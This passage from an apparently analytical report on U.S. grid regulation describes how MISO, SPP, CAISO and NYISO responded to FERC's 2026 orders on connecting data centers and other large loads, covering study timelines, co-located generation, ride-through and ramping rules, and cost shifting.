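The regulators also act as a group through the Organization of MISO States. According to its slides, *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026), the organization joined FERC's case on MISO as a party and planned to hold meetings on large loads about every two weeks.

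Under this arrangement, a data center developer that dislikes the local utility's terms often can't buy power from another supplier, and an independent power producer may need the utility's cooperation to sell to a data center. Both problems came up in the dispute over MISO's joint study.

### Expedited reviews before the June order

MISO's transmission owners study new loads on their own networks and propose the upgrades those loads require. MISO reviews these proposals in a yearly regional plan. A utility that can't wait for the plan can request an expedited project review, which MISO (2026) described in workshop slides as a quick analysis of emerging needs such as large loads.

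Utilities have used this option far more as data centers have grown. The expedited projects in MISO's 2020 plan supported about 100 MW of large loads, compared with 2,700 MW in the 2024 plan and 9,700 MW in the 2025 plan. By the summer of 2026, MISO had approved projects supporting 17,800 MW for that year's plan, and utilities had proposed projects for 8,600 MW more. Together, these projects would support 26,400 MW, more than a fifth of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025.

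MISO was already reviewing transmission upgrades for many data centers before FERC acted. FERC objected that the tariff did not establish how MISO or the transmission owners would study a large load on time, or what the customer had to do in return. A transmission review also leaves out a data center's power plant, which has to go through the generator queue. MISO estimated that studying a load and its plant one after the other took at least 180 days.

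MISO has had a separate fast track for urgently needed power plants, the Expedited Resource Addition Study, since 2025. FERC rejected the first version in May 2025. MISO then capped the program at 68 projects and required state regulators or their local equivalents to confirm in writing that each project was necessary, for instance to serve a new load that nobody had planned for, Utility Dive reported. FERC accepted that version. It later let MISO study 15 projects a quarter instead of 10, according to RTO Insider's *generator interconnection agreement (GIA)*, a page of news summaries. The program is in force, but opponents have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to FERC's list of court cases.

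### The July 20 report on generation

MISO told FERC that the region has enough capacity, based on current forecasts and planned new plants. A 2026 survey by MISO and the Organization of MISO States projected enough capacity for the next five years. The last capacity auction supported that view for the near term. Every zone had sufficient resources in all four seasons, at a yearly average price of $116 to $126 per megawatt per day, according to the May edition of MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026). PJM's July auction, for a later year, cleared at its price cap of $325.

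The five-year projection is less certain because it depends on companies finishing plants on schedule. MISO expected them to add a record 14,700 MW in 2026, but MISO counts only 8,000 MW of that toward the region's needs, partly because solar and wind farms depend on the weather. The expedited reviews in the 2025 and 2026 plans support 36,100 MW of new large loads. Supplying them all would take about four and a half years of construction at the 2026 pace, not counting the construction needed to replace retiring plants. Many of the data centers will open gradually and some won't open at all, but there is still little room for delays. In May 2026, developers held signed connection agreements for 86,000 MW of plants they had not built, and half of that capacity was behind schedule.

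MISO also responded to FERC by speeding up its generator queue, which held 802 projects totaling 167,000 MW. The first study phase once took up to two years. With new software, MISO finished it in 54 business days for the latest group of projects, and it is adapting the software for the later phases.

FERC has also approved a faster way for MISO to study the older groups in its queue. These groups total about 125,000 MW of generation and storage and would otherwise have faced delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). The Organization of MISO States had supported the plan, telling FERC that it could "materially accelerate" the work while leaving MISO responsible for reliability (Howland, 2026, *States, renewable developers back MISO’s accelerated interconnection queue plan*). The change helps data centers only indirectly, because construction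 already lags well behind signed agreements.

### Plants that send no power to the grid

MISO filed its first proposal, the Zero Injection Generator Interconnection Agreement (ZGIA), on August 18. State regulators had expected it on July 31. The agreement would let a developer connect a power plant to serve a large load at the same substation and voltage, provided the plant sends no power to the wider grid. MISO had been working on the idea before the June order.

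The review would take 90 days, much less than the normal generator queue, because engineers would have little to study. Utility Dive's *Google, Xcel, others back MISO’s ‘zero injection’ large-load proposal* (2026) gives the two main limits:

- The plant's capacity could not exceed the load's demand. A 300 MW data center could have a plant of up to 300 MW.
- The plant could not require network upgrades beyond the substation, apart from protection equipment at an adjacent one.

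The size limit alone doesn't prevent exports. If the 300 MW data center cut its demand to 200 MW while the plant was running at full power, 100 MW would flow to the grid unless the plant also reduced its output. MISO's proposal therefore includes operating requirements as well as a study process.

AES Indiana, Ameren, Dairyland Power Cooperative and other utilities told FERC that the agreement would create a uniform service and avoid disrupting the existing queue. Two clean energy trade groups, Advanced Energy United and the Solar Energy Industries Association, also supported it. The solar group favored the restriction to co-located plants because it avoids the question of whether the grid could deliver their power elsewhere. The Clean Grid Alliance, in an RTO Insider opinion piece, called the first version workable but urged MISO to make more room for clean energy in its plans for large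 loads.

Google called the proposal a "step forward" but asked MISO to include plants and loads that connect through two substations, a layout Google expects to be common in "energy parks." MISO's version is also much narrower than FERC's suggested definition of electrically proximate plants. In late August, MISO told FERC that it would address nearby plants in a later filing.

The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental and community groups supported the goal but asked FERC to make MISO rework the plan. They argued that it could shift costs to other customers in ways that states would struggle to sort out, cause avoidable shortages, and give these plants a lasting advantage over projects in the normal queue. The cost argument depends on whether the data center can draw power from the grid when its plant fails. If it can draw 300 MW, the utility needs lines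 and reserves for 300 MW, even though the data center rarely uses them. The 90-day review alone doesn't protect other customers from those costs, so the protection would have to come from the transmission service the utility buys and the retail price the state approves.

### Reliability requirements and the computational load class

On August 28, MISO proposed conditions that large loads would have to meet before connecting. The proposal defines a large load as any load above 50 MW, and a computational load as a large load with at least 25 MW of computing equipment, such as servers, data storage and networking hardware. A 200 MW steel mill would be only a large load, while a 60 MW site with 35 MW of servers and 25 MW of cooling would be both. A 40 MW data center would not meet either definition.

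MISO told FERC that computational loads can change their demand quickly and in unison, and that their power electronics respond distinctively to grid disturbances. Putting these loads in a separate class lets MISO apply the strictest requirements to data centers without imposing them on factories.

All large loads would have to supply basic information, computer models of their equipment, and day-ahead and real-time forecasts of their demand. The duty would formally fall on the company that buys transmission service for the load, as FERC had suggested. For a computational load, that company would also have to provide readings from phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second and timestamp each reading precisely. After a disturbance, engineers can compare readings from different sites to see which data center reacted first and check whether the developer's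 model predicted the reaction.

#### Ramping

MISO's ramp limits would apply to computational loads in normal operation, such as when a large computing job starts or ends. Supply has to match demand at every moment, but MISO sends power plants new instructions only every five minutes. If a data center drops 400 MW within seconds, the plants produce 400 MW too much until they reduce output. The surplus pushes up the grid's frequency and can suddenly change the flow on nearby lines. A slower decline gives MISO time to lower the plants' output.

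A data center can meet such a limit by staggering its computing jobs or using batteries to absorb the sudden changes. Both cost money, so developers will care a lot about the exact rate.

#### Ride-through

When lightning strikes a line or a tree falls on it, current rushes into the fault and the voltage drops over a wide area. Breakers normally disconnect the damaged line in about a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Lights may flicker, but most equipment keeps running.

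A data center's backup system protects its servers from this kind of dip. It may switch the whole building to batteries and then to diesel generators, and the building may stay off the grid until someone switches it back. This works well for one building, but when dozens of data centers near the same fault do it, the grid loses a large amount of demand at once. Voltage and frequency rise, and power plants may shut down to avoid damage, which can turn a minor fault into a serious one.

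A ride-through rule specifies how deep a dip the load must endure and for how long. The required time is normally shorter for deeper dips. MISO's proposal would set minimum standards for both voltage and frequency, to prevent unnecessary disconnections and sudden load cuts initiated by the customer. A data center could still disconnect in a disturbance that exceeds those standards.

The risk extends beyond one operator's region. Most of MISO shares the Eastern Interconnection with PJM, so the July disturbance in PJM also affected the frequency in MISO.

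MISO went further than PJM on ramping, which PJM left for later, but was more lenient toward projects already under way. PJM would give existing data centers a year to comply with its ride-through rules, whereas MISO proposed to exempt existing and nearly complete commercial arrangements from its new requirements, as Utility Dive reported. Most of the large loads in MISO's recent plans have yet to open, so rules for new projects could still cover much of the future risk. The share covered depends on how many of those projects count as "nearly complete," and utilities have already won approval for lines to serve many of them.

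MISO asked for a start date of December 4, 2026.

### One study for the data center and its power plant

MISO next filed the joint study, which it calls the Large Load Addition Resource Study (LARS), on October 2. One team of engineers would study the transmission a new load needs while another studied its new power plant, and both would use the same assumptions. After 120 days, the load would have approved transmission and the plant would have the right to connect.

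MISO's August draft set a minimum load of 250 MW and required a firm contract between the load and a new plant, as well as full control of the plant's site. The plant had to be able to start operating within three years, and its capacity could be up to 150% of the load's demand. The version MISO filed covers loads larger than 200 MW and new plants in the same local resource zone, which generally means the same state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*).

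That last limit matters more for solar and wind than for gas. A 500 MW data center could bring up to 750 MW of new plants. If MISO counted them at the average rate for all the plants it expected in 2026, they would supply about 410 MW of dependable capacity, and the utility would have to find the rest elsewhere. A 750 MW gas plant would count for much more.

Under the draft, a 500 MW project would also have paid $15.7 million upfront to apply, 3.6 times the entry cost of the normal queue, according to Modo Energy's *MISO proposes a fast track interconnection queue for 30 co-located data centers* (2026). Nearly all of that was a payment of $30,000 per megawatt, refundable if the developer withdrew before signing a connection agreement. New Project Media's *QUEUE UPDATE* reported an additional $250,000 application fee. Because most of the money was refundable, a developer that could borrow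 cheaply would have lost little by applying for a doubtful project and then withdrawing.

MISO planned to accept up to ten pairs of loads and power plants in each of three cycles a year, or 30 pairs annually. Its 2026 transmission plan already contained 104 expedited projects, so under that limit many data centers would still go through the existing reviews.

FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a load alone. MISO would take 120 days to study the load and the plant together, which seems reasonable next to the year PJM wants for its own joint study. The comparison somewhat favors MISO, because MISO would study only a few selected pairs, while PJM wants to study every project in a cycle.

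States and clean energy groups opposed the plan in October, objecting that it lacked protections for ratepayers and favored vertically integrated utilities over independent power producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*). The second complaint reflects the draft's application rules, which allowed only a utility or other supplier to retail customers to apply, so an independent producer could take part only together with one. A utility that wanted to build the plant itself would have had little reason to help a competitor. MISO could reduce that problem by letting a data center and an independent producer apply directly and limiting the utility's role to confirming the connection, but that would weaken the utilities' responsibility for supply.

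The states' opposition matters because MISO's approach relies on state regulators to protect customers. The states had supported the faster generator queue only weeks earlier, so they were not simply opposed to moving faster.

### Non-firm service and the November response

MISO made its last filing on November 16. In August, it had planned for this filing to cover a non-firm transmission service and a general application and study process, with protections against cost shifting. It had scheduled a related service, the firm service step-up, for September.

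The step-up would give a data center some firm service at the start and more as the utility finishes each upgrade. The non-firm service, which MISO calls Flexible Large Load Interconnection and Transmission Service, would let a load use spare transmission capacity in the meantime, provided that MISO could cut it off.

In the hypothetical example below, a 400 MW data center opens in 2027 where the grid can reliably supply 150 MW, and the utility finishes upgrades in 2029 and 2031. The example assumes that the data center's supplier may combine the two services.

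| Period | Firm service | Non-firm service | Without either service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2029 | 150 MW | Up to 250 MW | No service |
| 2029 to 2031 | 250 MW | Up to 150 MW | No service |
| From 2031 | 400 MW | None needed | 400 MW |

In this case, the two services would provide the first power four years earlier. Backup generators can cover a loss of 250 MW for 20 hours a year, but a data center that loses that much every summer afternoon probably needs its own power plant.

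The energy policy writer Arushi Sharma Frank noted that FERC's June order also referred MISO to permanent services like PJM's firm and non-firm contract demand. In its August outline, MISO described its non-firm service as interim. If the November filing offers only that interim service, FERC has good reason to keep this part of the June case open.

Under the general application process, a project would have to meet milestones as its study proceeds. MISO's August outline set no length for that study. FERC's range of 60 to 90 days would be harder to meet here than in the joint study, because this process would have to handle every large load, including those whose utilities already have enough generation.

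MISO planned to address cost shifting in the same process. FERC had asked it for the same kind of cost recovery agreement as in PJM, and the Organization of MISO States expected individual transmission owners to make their own filings.

### The dispute over bidding for transmission lines

A separate case concerns construction, which usually takes much longer than the studies. In 2011, FERC's Order No. 1000 ended utilities' automatic right under federal tariffs to build certain lines chosen in a regional plan and paid for across the region. Companies in MISO and SPP may have to compete to build those lines, but some state laws still give the local utility the first chance.

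In April 2026 a group of utilities that included ITC, a transmission company, complained to FERC that these competitions delay service to new power plants and large loads. The ROFR Coalition (2026), named for the "right of first refusal" its members want back, asked FERC either to exempt any line that a new plant or load needs, if the competition would delay its service, or to suspend the competitions for five years. It estimated that local utilities could build the lines 18 to 24 months faster without bidding.

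If that estimate is right, bidding delays some projects far more than slow studies do, since MISO's joint study would save about 60 days. But the estimate comes from companies that would get the work without competing for it, and it applies only to lines that go out to bid. Many of the upgrades in MISO's expedited reviews don't go out to bid, because they are new substations or stronger local lines that one utility's zone pays for.

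Supporters of bidding argue that it lowers prices. If competing offers cut the cost of a $1 billion line by 10%, customers across the region would save $100 million before financing costs, while most of the benefit of an earlier finish would go to the data centers and plants waiting for the line. Exempting those lines from bidding would therefore be easier to justify if the data centers guaranteed to pay any extra cost. Utilities could also use the narrower remedy to exempt most large regional lines, because nearly any such line will help connect some new plant or load.

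In its May answer to the complaint, MISO (2026) agreed that planning, reviewing and building these projects should be as efficient as possible. It described its expedited reviews, its fast track for generators and the new rules its working group was drafting. Those measures shorten the work before a line is approved, but they would not remove the time a competition takes afterward.

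## SPP: a fast process approved before the June orders

SPP, which runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana, had already changed many of the rules that FERC questioned in June. In January 2026, FERC accepted SPP's new study process for large loads and a quick way to connect the power plants that serve them. On June 5, it accepted a temporary service for data centers willing to have their power cut.

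The law firm Baker Botts noted that each of the six June orders begins by acknowledging progress in SPP and PJM. FERC's suggested definition of a large load follows SPP's, according to National Law Review. In a statement published with FERC's January order, Commissioner David Rosner had already urged other regions to consider similar proposals.

### Studying a load before its power plant exists

SPP used to study a new load only if the utility serving it had enough generation to cover its ten-year forecast. Many requests stalled for that reason, according to *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*, a blog post by the compliance firm Certrec. A utility that wanted to sign up a data center first and build a plant for it later could not find out which power lines it would need.

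SPP's Provisional Load Process, in effect since August 4, 2025, lets it also count planned plants. In exchange, the utility pays directly for the grid upgrades, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts SPP's Provisional Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains. The consultancy CES calls the process a partial solution in *Large Load Interconnection in SPP* because it guarantees neither firm transmission service nor a connection for the planned plant.

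SPP also had evidence that it was losing customers. Requests from loads above 100 MW peaked at nearly 11,000 MW in 2022 and fell to about 6,000 MW in 2024. SPP told FERC that its slow studies might partly explain the drop, though cryptocurrency miners or other companies may have wanted less power.

In July 2025, SPP's members resoundingly rejected a proposed tariff change for large loads, and some complained that SPP was rushing it outside the normal process, according to RTO Insider's *SPP MOPC Briefs* (2025). SPP nevertheless filed a proposal with FERC on October 24, one day after Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC his own. By then nobody opposed SPP's proposal outright. SPP (2025) asked for a start date of January 15, 2026, and FERC approved the rules on January 14.

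### The 90-day load study

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) sets out two size thresholds. SPP's rules cover a new commercial or industrial load of at least 50 MW at a single site if it connects above 69 kilovolts. At 69 kilovolts or below, the threshold is 10 MW, because the same load can have a larger effect on a lower-voltage line and SPP has many such lines in the east of its region. SPP's rules would cover a 30 MW data center on a 69-kilovolt line, but the definition FERC suggested in June would not. Expansions of the same size also count, but batteries do not.

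Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center in Kansas, and the local utility doesn't yet have a power plant to serve it. The utility applies for a new delivery point, the place where the data center will take power from the grid. SPP's existing rules require a basic study of that request, and the January rules add as many as three more.

| Study | Who does it | When it is necessary | Payment in advance |
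|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery point study | SPP | Always | $10,000 fee and $100,000 deposit |
| Electromagnetic transient study | SPP | If the first study finds weaknesses | $200,000 deposit |
| Supplemental connection study | Transmission owner | If the owner asks for it | $25,000 deposit |

In the delivery point study, engineers look for overloaded lines and dangerous fault currents. If the data center would expose a weak part of the grid, SPP runs the more detailed simulation to check whether the data center's electronics would set off oscillations or disconnect during a disturbance. The transmission owner can skip its own supplemental study if the basic one provided enough information.

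If the Kansas data center needs all three, its utility pays $335,000 in advance, or about $1,100 per megawatt. SPP and the owner refund whatever they don't spend and bill the utility for any extra cost. FERC agreed with SPP that the deposits would help discourage speculative requests, though deposits this small mainly cover the engineers' time.

SPP has 90 calendar days to finish the delivery point study, starting when it has the signed agreement, the technical data and the deposit. If the utility doesn't return the agreement and payment within 30 days, SPP treats the request as withdrawn. SPP can take longer than 90 days if it notifies the utility and estimates how much more time it needs. The January order sets no separate deadline for the electromagnetic simulation, which would be the hardest part to finish quickly.

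Who pays for the resulting upgrades depends on whether the utility already has enough generation. If it does, SPP spreads the cost among its transmission customers, according to SPP's *Third Quarter RTO Update* (2026), slides for Missouri's regulators. A utility that uses the provisional process pays the cost itself until its new plants have firm service. The Kansas data center could need the same new line in either case, so the difference has little to do with which customer caused the expense.

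### Rules for operating the data center

Before the data center can draw power, the company that registers it in SPP's market must accept duties that FERC later suggested for PJM, including hourly forecasts, live measurements and remote disconnection. The transmission owner installs a phasor measurement unit at the utility's expense. SPP limits ramping to 20 MW per minute unless it instructs otherwise. SPP put the detailed ride-through standards in a document outside the tariff and planned to revise them as national standards develop.

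SPP's market monitor supported the filing but saw two gaps. The rules required forecasts but did not reward accurate ones, even though power plant schedules increasingly depend on them. Existing large loads were also exempt from the new requirements unless they expanded. The monitor wanted the requirements to apply to those loads immediately, or at least a plan to apply them soon. PJM's disturbance in July 2026 made the second concern more convincing, because the data centers that switched to backup power were all existing ones.

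### A power plant within two substations

The second part of the January rules lets a developer connect a generating plant quickly if the plant serves only a large load nearby. The plant has to be within two substations of the load, or within one if it connects to a 765-kilovolt line. One plant can serve several large loads if they involve no more than five substations in total.

Suppose a developer plans a 350 MW gas plant one substation away from the Kansas data center. It can apply at any time, and it pays a $20,000 application fee, a $250,000 study deposit, and $8,000 in security for each megawatt it wants to send to the grid. For the full 350 MW, the total is $3.07 million. The developer must also control the site and show some progress, such as a signed contract or an application for a land use permit. It must start the plant within five years of signing the study agreement.

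SPP limits the plant's size as well:

*maximum accredited capacity = the load's demand × the higher of 125% or (110% + the planning reserve margin)*

Accredited capacity is the amount SPP counts on when need is greatest, and the reserve margin is the extra capacity utilities must hold. If the margin were 20%, the limit would be 130% of 300 MW, or 390 MW, and the gas plant would fit. A solar farm with a much higher maximum output could also fit, because SPP counts only part of that output.

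Enchanted Rock, a company that supplies on-site power, asked FERC to raise the 125% figure to 150%. It argued that data centers often need spare generators to keep running almost without interruption. SPP replied that its limit applies to the capacity it studies for the grid, and that a developer can still install as many backup generators as it likes. Enchanted Rock then dropped its request.

#### Matching the plant to the load

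Once the plant opens, SPP won't normally schedule it to produce more than the data center's forecast demand in that hour. If the data center is forecast to use 240 MW overnight, the 350 MW plant is limited to 240 MW unless SPP needs more in an emergency. Rosner called this limited connection the "secret sauce" of SPP's proposal because it reduces the need for grid upgrades. An inaccurate forecast would set the limit above or below the data center's actual demand, so the market monitor's complaint about forecasts has some practical importance.

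#### How 150 days compares with the normal queue

FERC put the whole process at 150 days. SPP checks the application in 15 days and completes the study in 90, then the parties have 45 days to negotiate a contract. The total doesn't include time to correct a faulty application or wait for final signatures, which could add several weeks. SPP studies the plants one at a time and may have to repeat a later applicant's study if an earlier applicant withdraws.

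FERC compared the 150 days with 12 months for SPP's normal generator study. But 12 months is the study's intended length, and SPP has had a serious backlog. In early 2026, SPP still listed a group of generator requests from 2018 as active or pending, according to its quarterly figures (SPP, 2026). The quick process may therefore have saved a developer choosing between the two at that time far more time than FERC's comparison suggests.

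The fast process's advantage could shrink as SPP's normal process improves. On March 13, 2026, FERC accepted SPP's plan to combine generator studies with regional transmission planning. SPP expected studies under the combined process to take seven months on average, according to *GI Backlog AI, Automation, and Process Reform*, slides by Swierczek, SPP's manager of generator connections. If SPP achieves that, the fast process will save about two months.

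SPP also had to show that plants using the fast process would not harm projects already waiting. Outside consultants do most of the work and are paid from the developer's deposit. SPP leaves the new plants out of its normal generator studies until it updates the underlying grid models, so they can't raise the upgrade costs of projects already under study. Later projects will be studied with those plants in the models and may have less room on nearby lines. The developer may also have to help pay for large lines planned jointly with MISO if its plant affects them.

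#### What the plant's contract leaves out

The contract lets the plant connect but gives it no right to deliver power to the data center. Delivery requires transmission service, and at first the plant can get only non-firm service or firm service for less than a year. Long-term firm service requires another study. If the utility wants the plant to count toward its normal network service, the plant must also obtain ordinary connection rights.

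The limited connection ends automatically five years after the plant opens. A developer that wants to keep the plant on the grid must complete SPP's normal generator process before then. SPP's August slides also list a permanent version for a plant that shares a substation connection with the load and sends no power to the grid. This version is much like the agreement MISO proposed that month.

The fast process therefore postpones much of the study work. This may be worthwhile, because the plant can help supply the data center while SPP completes the remaining studies. However, a bank making a 20-year loan will still want to know what happens after year five.

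### Power before firm service is ready

The third part deals with data centers that are ready before the lines or power plants they need. Utility Dive reported that SPP can serve such a data center with spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while its utility arranges firm service. SPP calls this conditional high impact large load service. FERC accepted the service after SPP filed it a second time, according to White & Case's *FERC approves SPP consolidated generator interconnection and transmission planning process*.

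SPP can cut the service when lines are overloaded or the region is short of generation. The study takes up to 90 days, and the utility pays directly for any upgrades the service needs. The data center also can't enter SPP's demand response programs, which pay customers to use less power when the grid is strained. Paying it would make little sense, since it has already accepted those cuts in return for an earlier start.

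PJM compared its curtailment plan to this service, but an SPP customer can refuse the cuts and wait for firm service. SPP's service is stricter than PJM's interim service because it has a seven-year limit, while PJM's lasts until the utility finishes the upgrades. According to the August slides, the seven years begin when SPP completes its study, so time spent building the data center counts toward the limit.

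The table below shows how the Kansas data center would move through all three processes if both applicants filed complete requests at the start of January 2027 and SPP met its deadlines.

| Date | Event | Data center's position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | SPP finishes the load studies | Knows what upgrades it needs |
| June 2027 | The gas plant gets its limited connection contract | Still under construction |
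| July 2028 | The data center opens | Up to 300 MW, which SPP can cut |
| January 2030 | The gas plant opens nearby | Probably fewer cuts while the plant runs |
| April 2034 | Conditional service ends | Must have firm service |
| January 2035 | The plant's limited connection ends | Needs the plant's permanent rights or another supply |

The plant's own connection lasts until January 2035, but the data center needs firm service by April 2034. If the utility is counting on this plant for that service, the plant has to complete the normal generator process by the earlier date. The utility could instead buy from another plant, but it would have to arrange that in time.

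How well the data center runs in the meantime depends on how often SPP cuts its power. If many data centers in the same area take conditional service, they will draw on the same spare capacity, and each new one will make cuts more likely for the rest.

Spare capacity on SPP's grid is already shrinking. SPP's peak demand could rise from about 58,000 MW in 2026 to as much as 110,000 MW by 2035, according to *SPP expands with new Colorado member, $22.8B transmission plan* (Walton, 2026). SPP's board approved the $22.8 billion plan in November. In August, SPP told Missouri's regulators that the plan had to solve five times as many problems as before. Seven years is probably enough time to build most local upgrades, but a data center that depends on one of the largest new lines would have less margin.

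SPP is also looking for more generation. It has a separate expedited study for plants that utilities need to maintain adequate supply. The August slides list 13,278 MW in that study, about 72% of it from conventional plants. The total is roughly a quarter of the growth in peak demand that SPP could face by 2035, before allowing for outages, bad weather and retiring plants.

### What SPP still had to fix

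Despite this progress, FERC's preliminary view in June was that SPP's tariff still lacked adequate rules for large and co-located loads. In August, SPP told Missouri's regulators which parts of the tariff it would review:

- **Studies and service agreements.** SPP would consider how its studies treat alternatives to new lines, and which of the operating duties belong in its service agreements.
- **Costs.** It would look at publishing a searchable list of some upgrades for large loads, and at a standard agreement to prevent cost shifting. The parties would be SPP, the transmission owner and the company buying transmission service.
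- **Co-location.** It would clarify who pays for services such as regulation and black start, and what kind of connection a co-located load needs.
- **Flexible loads.** It would compare its existing services with PJM's.

The list omits a large-load definition and a study deadline because SPP already had both. It also omits plants close to large loads, presumably because FERC had used SPP's process as a model for the other regions.

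Cost shifting looks like the most serious gap. SPP's study deposits cover only engineering. A utility that already has enough generation can still spread upgrade costs among other customers, even if the data center uses much less power than it requested.

SPP's flexible service is also temporary, whereas PJM's contract demand services would let a data center limit its use of the grid indefinitely. The closest option on SPP's list was Price Adaptive Load Service, which SPP was still developing. It would suit cryptocurrency miners or battery operators willing to stop drawing power when prices rise, but most data centers would find that much harder. The August slides show no equivalent of PJM's firm contract demand.

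SPP used the pause in its case to finish discussions with its members and seek its board's approval, then filed its package on November 18 and 19.

These changes are still proposals, so the rules FERC accepted before the June orders continue to apply. Protests are normally due on December 9 and 10, and FERC's 60 days to act end on January 17 and 18, 2027, unless SPP asked for a later start. If SPP has not proposed any permanent services for flexible loads, FERC could still keep the June case open over that issue.

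### Results so far

The 90 days in SPP's new rules cover a study, and even the quick generator process allows 150 days to reach a contract. SPP therefore overstates the speed of the process when it promotes the rules as a clear path to connection agreements within 90 days. Natasha Henderson, an SPP director, said on SPP's blog that "the impetus was speed to reliable power," which is a better standard for judging the results.

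The most useful figures come from Missouri, only part of which is in SPP. By August 19, 2026, about seven months after the load study rules took effect, SPP had counted 11 requests there, totaling 3,871 MW.

| Stage in Missouri | Requests | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Added to a service agreement | 2 | 568 MW |
| Under study | 5 | 725 MW |
| Potential or waiting for a study | 4 | 2,578 MW |

The two requests that reached service agreements show that projects can get through the process. But they account for only 15% of the megawatts, and a service agreement doesn't mean that a data center has started drawing power. About two-thirds of the demand had not reached a study. SPP described about 1,800 MW of that demand as potential or unknown, so much of it may never lead to a serious application.

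It is also unclear how much of this demand comes from data centers. Seven of the requests, totaling 2,618 MW, came from utilities that already had enough generation. SPP said 650 MW of that was for data centers but did not disclose what the other 1,968 MW was for. The remaining four requests used the provisional process.

The Missouri slides do not show when each request arrived or how long SPP took to finish a study, so the five requests under study could have been within SPP's 90-day deadline or past it. The slides also omit totals for the whole region and the number of customers using the quick generator route or conditional service. SPP's rules have been in effect longer than any other region's, but the slides don't show that it has connected data centers faster.

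In January, FERC could have required better evidence of whether the new processes were working. It instead declined the Solar Energy Industries Association's request to encourage SPP to report on this regularly, noting that SPP had promised to monitor the processes itself. SPP already publishes quarterly figures on its generator studies under another FERC rule, so publishing similar figures for loads would add little work. Even the start and finish dates of each study would show whether SPP meets its 90-day limit.

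## California, New York and New England

The operators for California, New York and New England also proposed changes instead of defending their tariffs. New York had nearly 12,000 MW of large loads waiting to connect in early 2026. California expected data centers to add 1,800 MW by 2030, and New England had seen few proposals. Despite this, New England probably proposed the biggest change of the three, because its tariff had no specific rules for large loads.

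### California

In California, a data center applies to its utility to connect to the grid. Utilities lead the work of connecting loads, while the grid operator, CAISO, leads the work of connecting power plants and planning new lines, according to its January issue paper (CAISO, 2026). The utilities study each load under their own federal and state tariffs. CAISO takes part in this work but has no formal application process for transmission service.

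CAISO doesn't sell transmission the way PJM does. It offers no traditional network service and no long-term firm reservations, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). Suppliers get access to the grid each day through CAISO's market. In PJM, FERC could create firm contract demand by capping network service at a fixed number of megawatts. CAISO has no network service to cap, so FERC's ideas for flexible loads are harder to apply there.

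In its June order to CAISO, FERC (2026) cited a state forecast that data center demand in CAISO's area would grow by 1,800 MW by 2030 and 4,900 MW by 2040. PJM's 2025 forecast of data center growth by 2030 was nearly 17 times the California figure for that year. But PG&E, which serves much of northern California, told FERC that by the end of 2024, large customers had requested transmission-level connections totaling about 41 times the megawatts of its existing customers at that level. The ratio probably reflects how few such customers PG&E had, and some of the requests will never lead to a data center.

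FERC made most of the same demands as in PJM and added co-location. In California, it was particularly concerned that the division of work between CAISO and the utilities could lead to incomplete studies and to disputes over responsibility and timing, according to Gravel2Gavel's *FERC Issues Show-Cause Orders*, a post on a law firm's blog. FERC also addressed the order to many transmission owners, including city utilities and a federal power agency, because CAISO can't make several of the changes alone.

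The California Public Utilities Commission told FERC that the state was better placed than federal regulators to deal with large and co-located loads. PG&E said that the existing processes worked well and defended its state-level rules. However, PG&E and CAISO generally supported standard study requirements that allowed for regional differences. The state commission also wanted more transparency about the cost of upgrades. California's Department of Water Resources, which runs the pumps of the state's main water system, worried that lines would be built for loads that never arrive.

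CAISO posted its first proposal for technical rules on June 15, three days before FERC's order, according to the initiative's web page, *Large loads* (2026). A broader version, *Large Loads Considerations Straw Proposal* (2026), followed on August 11. It covered technical standards, co-location and the data CAISO needs to monitor large loads on its grid, but left the cost rules to the transmission owners' tariffs.

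CAISO's board approved the plan on October 28. Two days later, CAISO posted new draft language with ride-through rules from a technical working group, and on November 16 it filed the tariff changes with FERC. Companies had only 17 days to review the ride-through language before the filing, although CAISO had been discussing technical requirements with them since at least March.

Leaving costs to the transmission owners makes legal sense because their tariffs already cover those costs. But it does little to address FERC's main concern, because two similar data centers in California could still face different terms if PG&E and Southern California Edison write separate cost recovery agreements. FERC may want to see what the owners propose before it closes the June case.

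CAISO had less to fix on generation than PJM did. California has no capacity auction like PJM's. Under a program that state and local authorities oversee, suppliers already have to secure capacity for their own customers, including any data centers they sign up. In its July report on generation, CAISO (2026) relied on the state's long-range planning but accepted that growing demand from data centers would need continued attention.

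### New York

New York's operator, NYISO, already had its own study of large loads, which PJM lacked. A developer first asks the utility for a rough analysis, then decides whether to apply for NYISO's system impact study. Once everyone involved has accepted that study, the utility designs the upgrades and estimates their cost. National Grid tells applicants that the actual cost could be up to 30% above the estimate or 15% below it, so a $40 million estimate could mean a bill of $34 million to $52 million.

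NYISO's queue grew from 6 large loads in 2022 to 48 at the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. The New York Public Service Commission (2026) counted 11,900 MW in the queue in February 2026, of which more than 8,300 MW had arrived in 2025. If the queue still held about 48 projects, they averaged roughly 250 MW each.

New York's policy had similar aims to FERC's. The state commission reasoned that a better connection process could benefit all customers if it brought new businesses to the state. Through her Energize NY Development Initiative, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's utility regulators to make connections fast and predictable while strictly protecting other customers from the cost of grid upgrades.

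FERC was not satisfied with NYISO's existing study. Its June order noted that NYISO had recognized the challenges of large and co-located loads but had proposed no tariff changes to address them, according to Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders Regarding Large Load Interconnection*. NYISO's latest step had been a technical bulletin on the study procedure, issued in November 2025. A bulletin can speed up a study, but it gives developers less certainty than a tariff because an operator can generally revise a bulletin without FERC's approval.

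NYISO agreed that the process needed work. In slides from February, NYISO (2026) proposed to make the studies shorter and more predictable and to clarify what happens when a developer changes its project. It also wanted milestones for when a large load should count in its reliability studies. If NYISO counts projects too early, it will predict shortages that never happen, but if it waits until construction starts, companies may not have time to build the power plants the state needs.

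#### A different kind of transmission service

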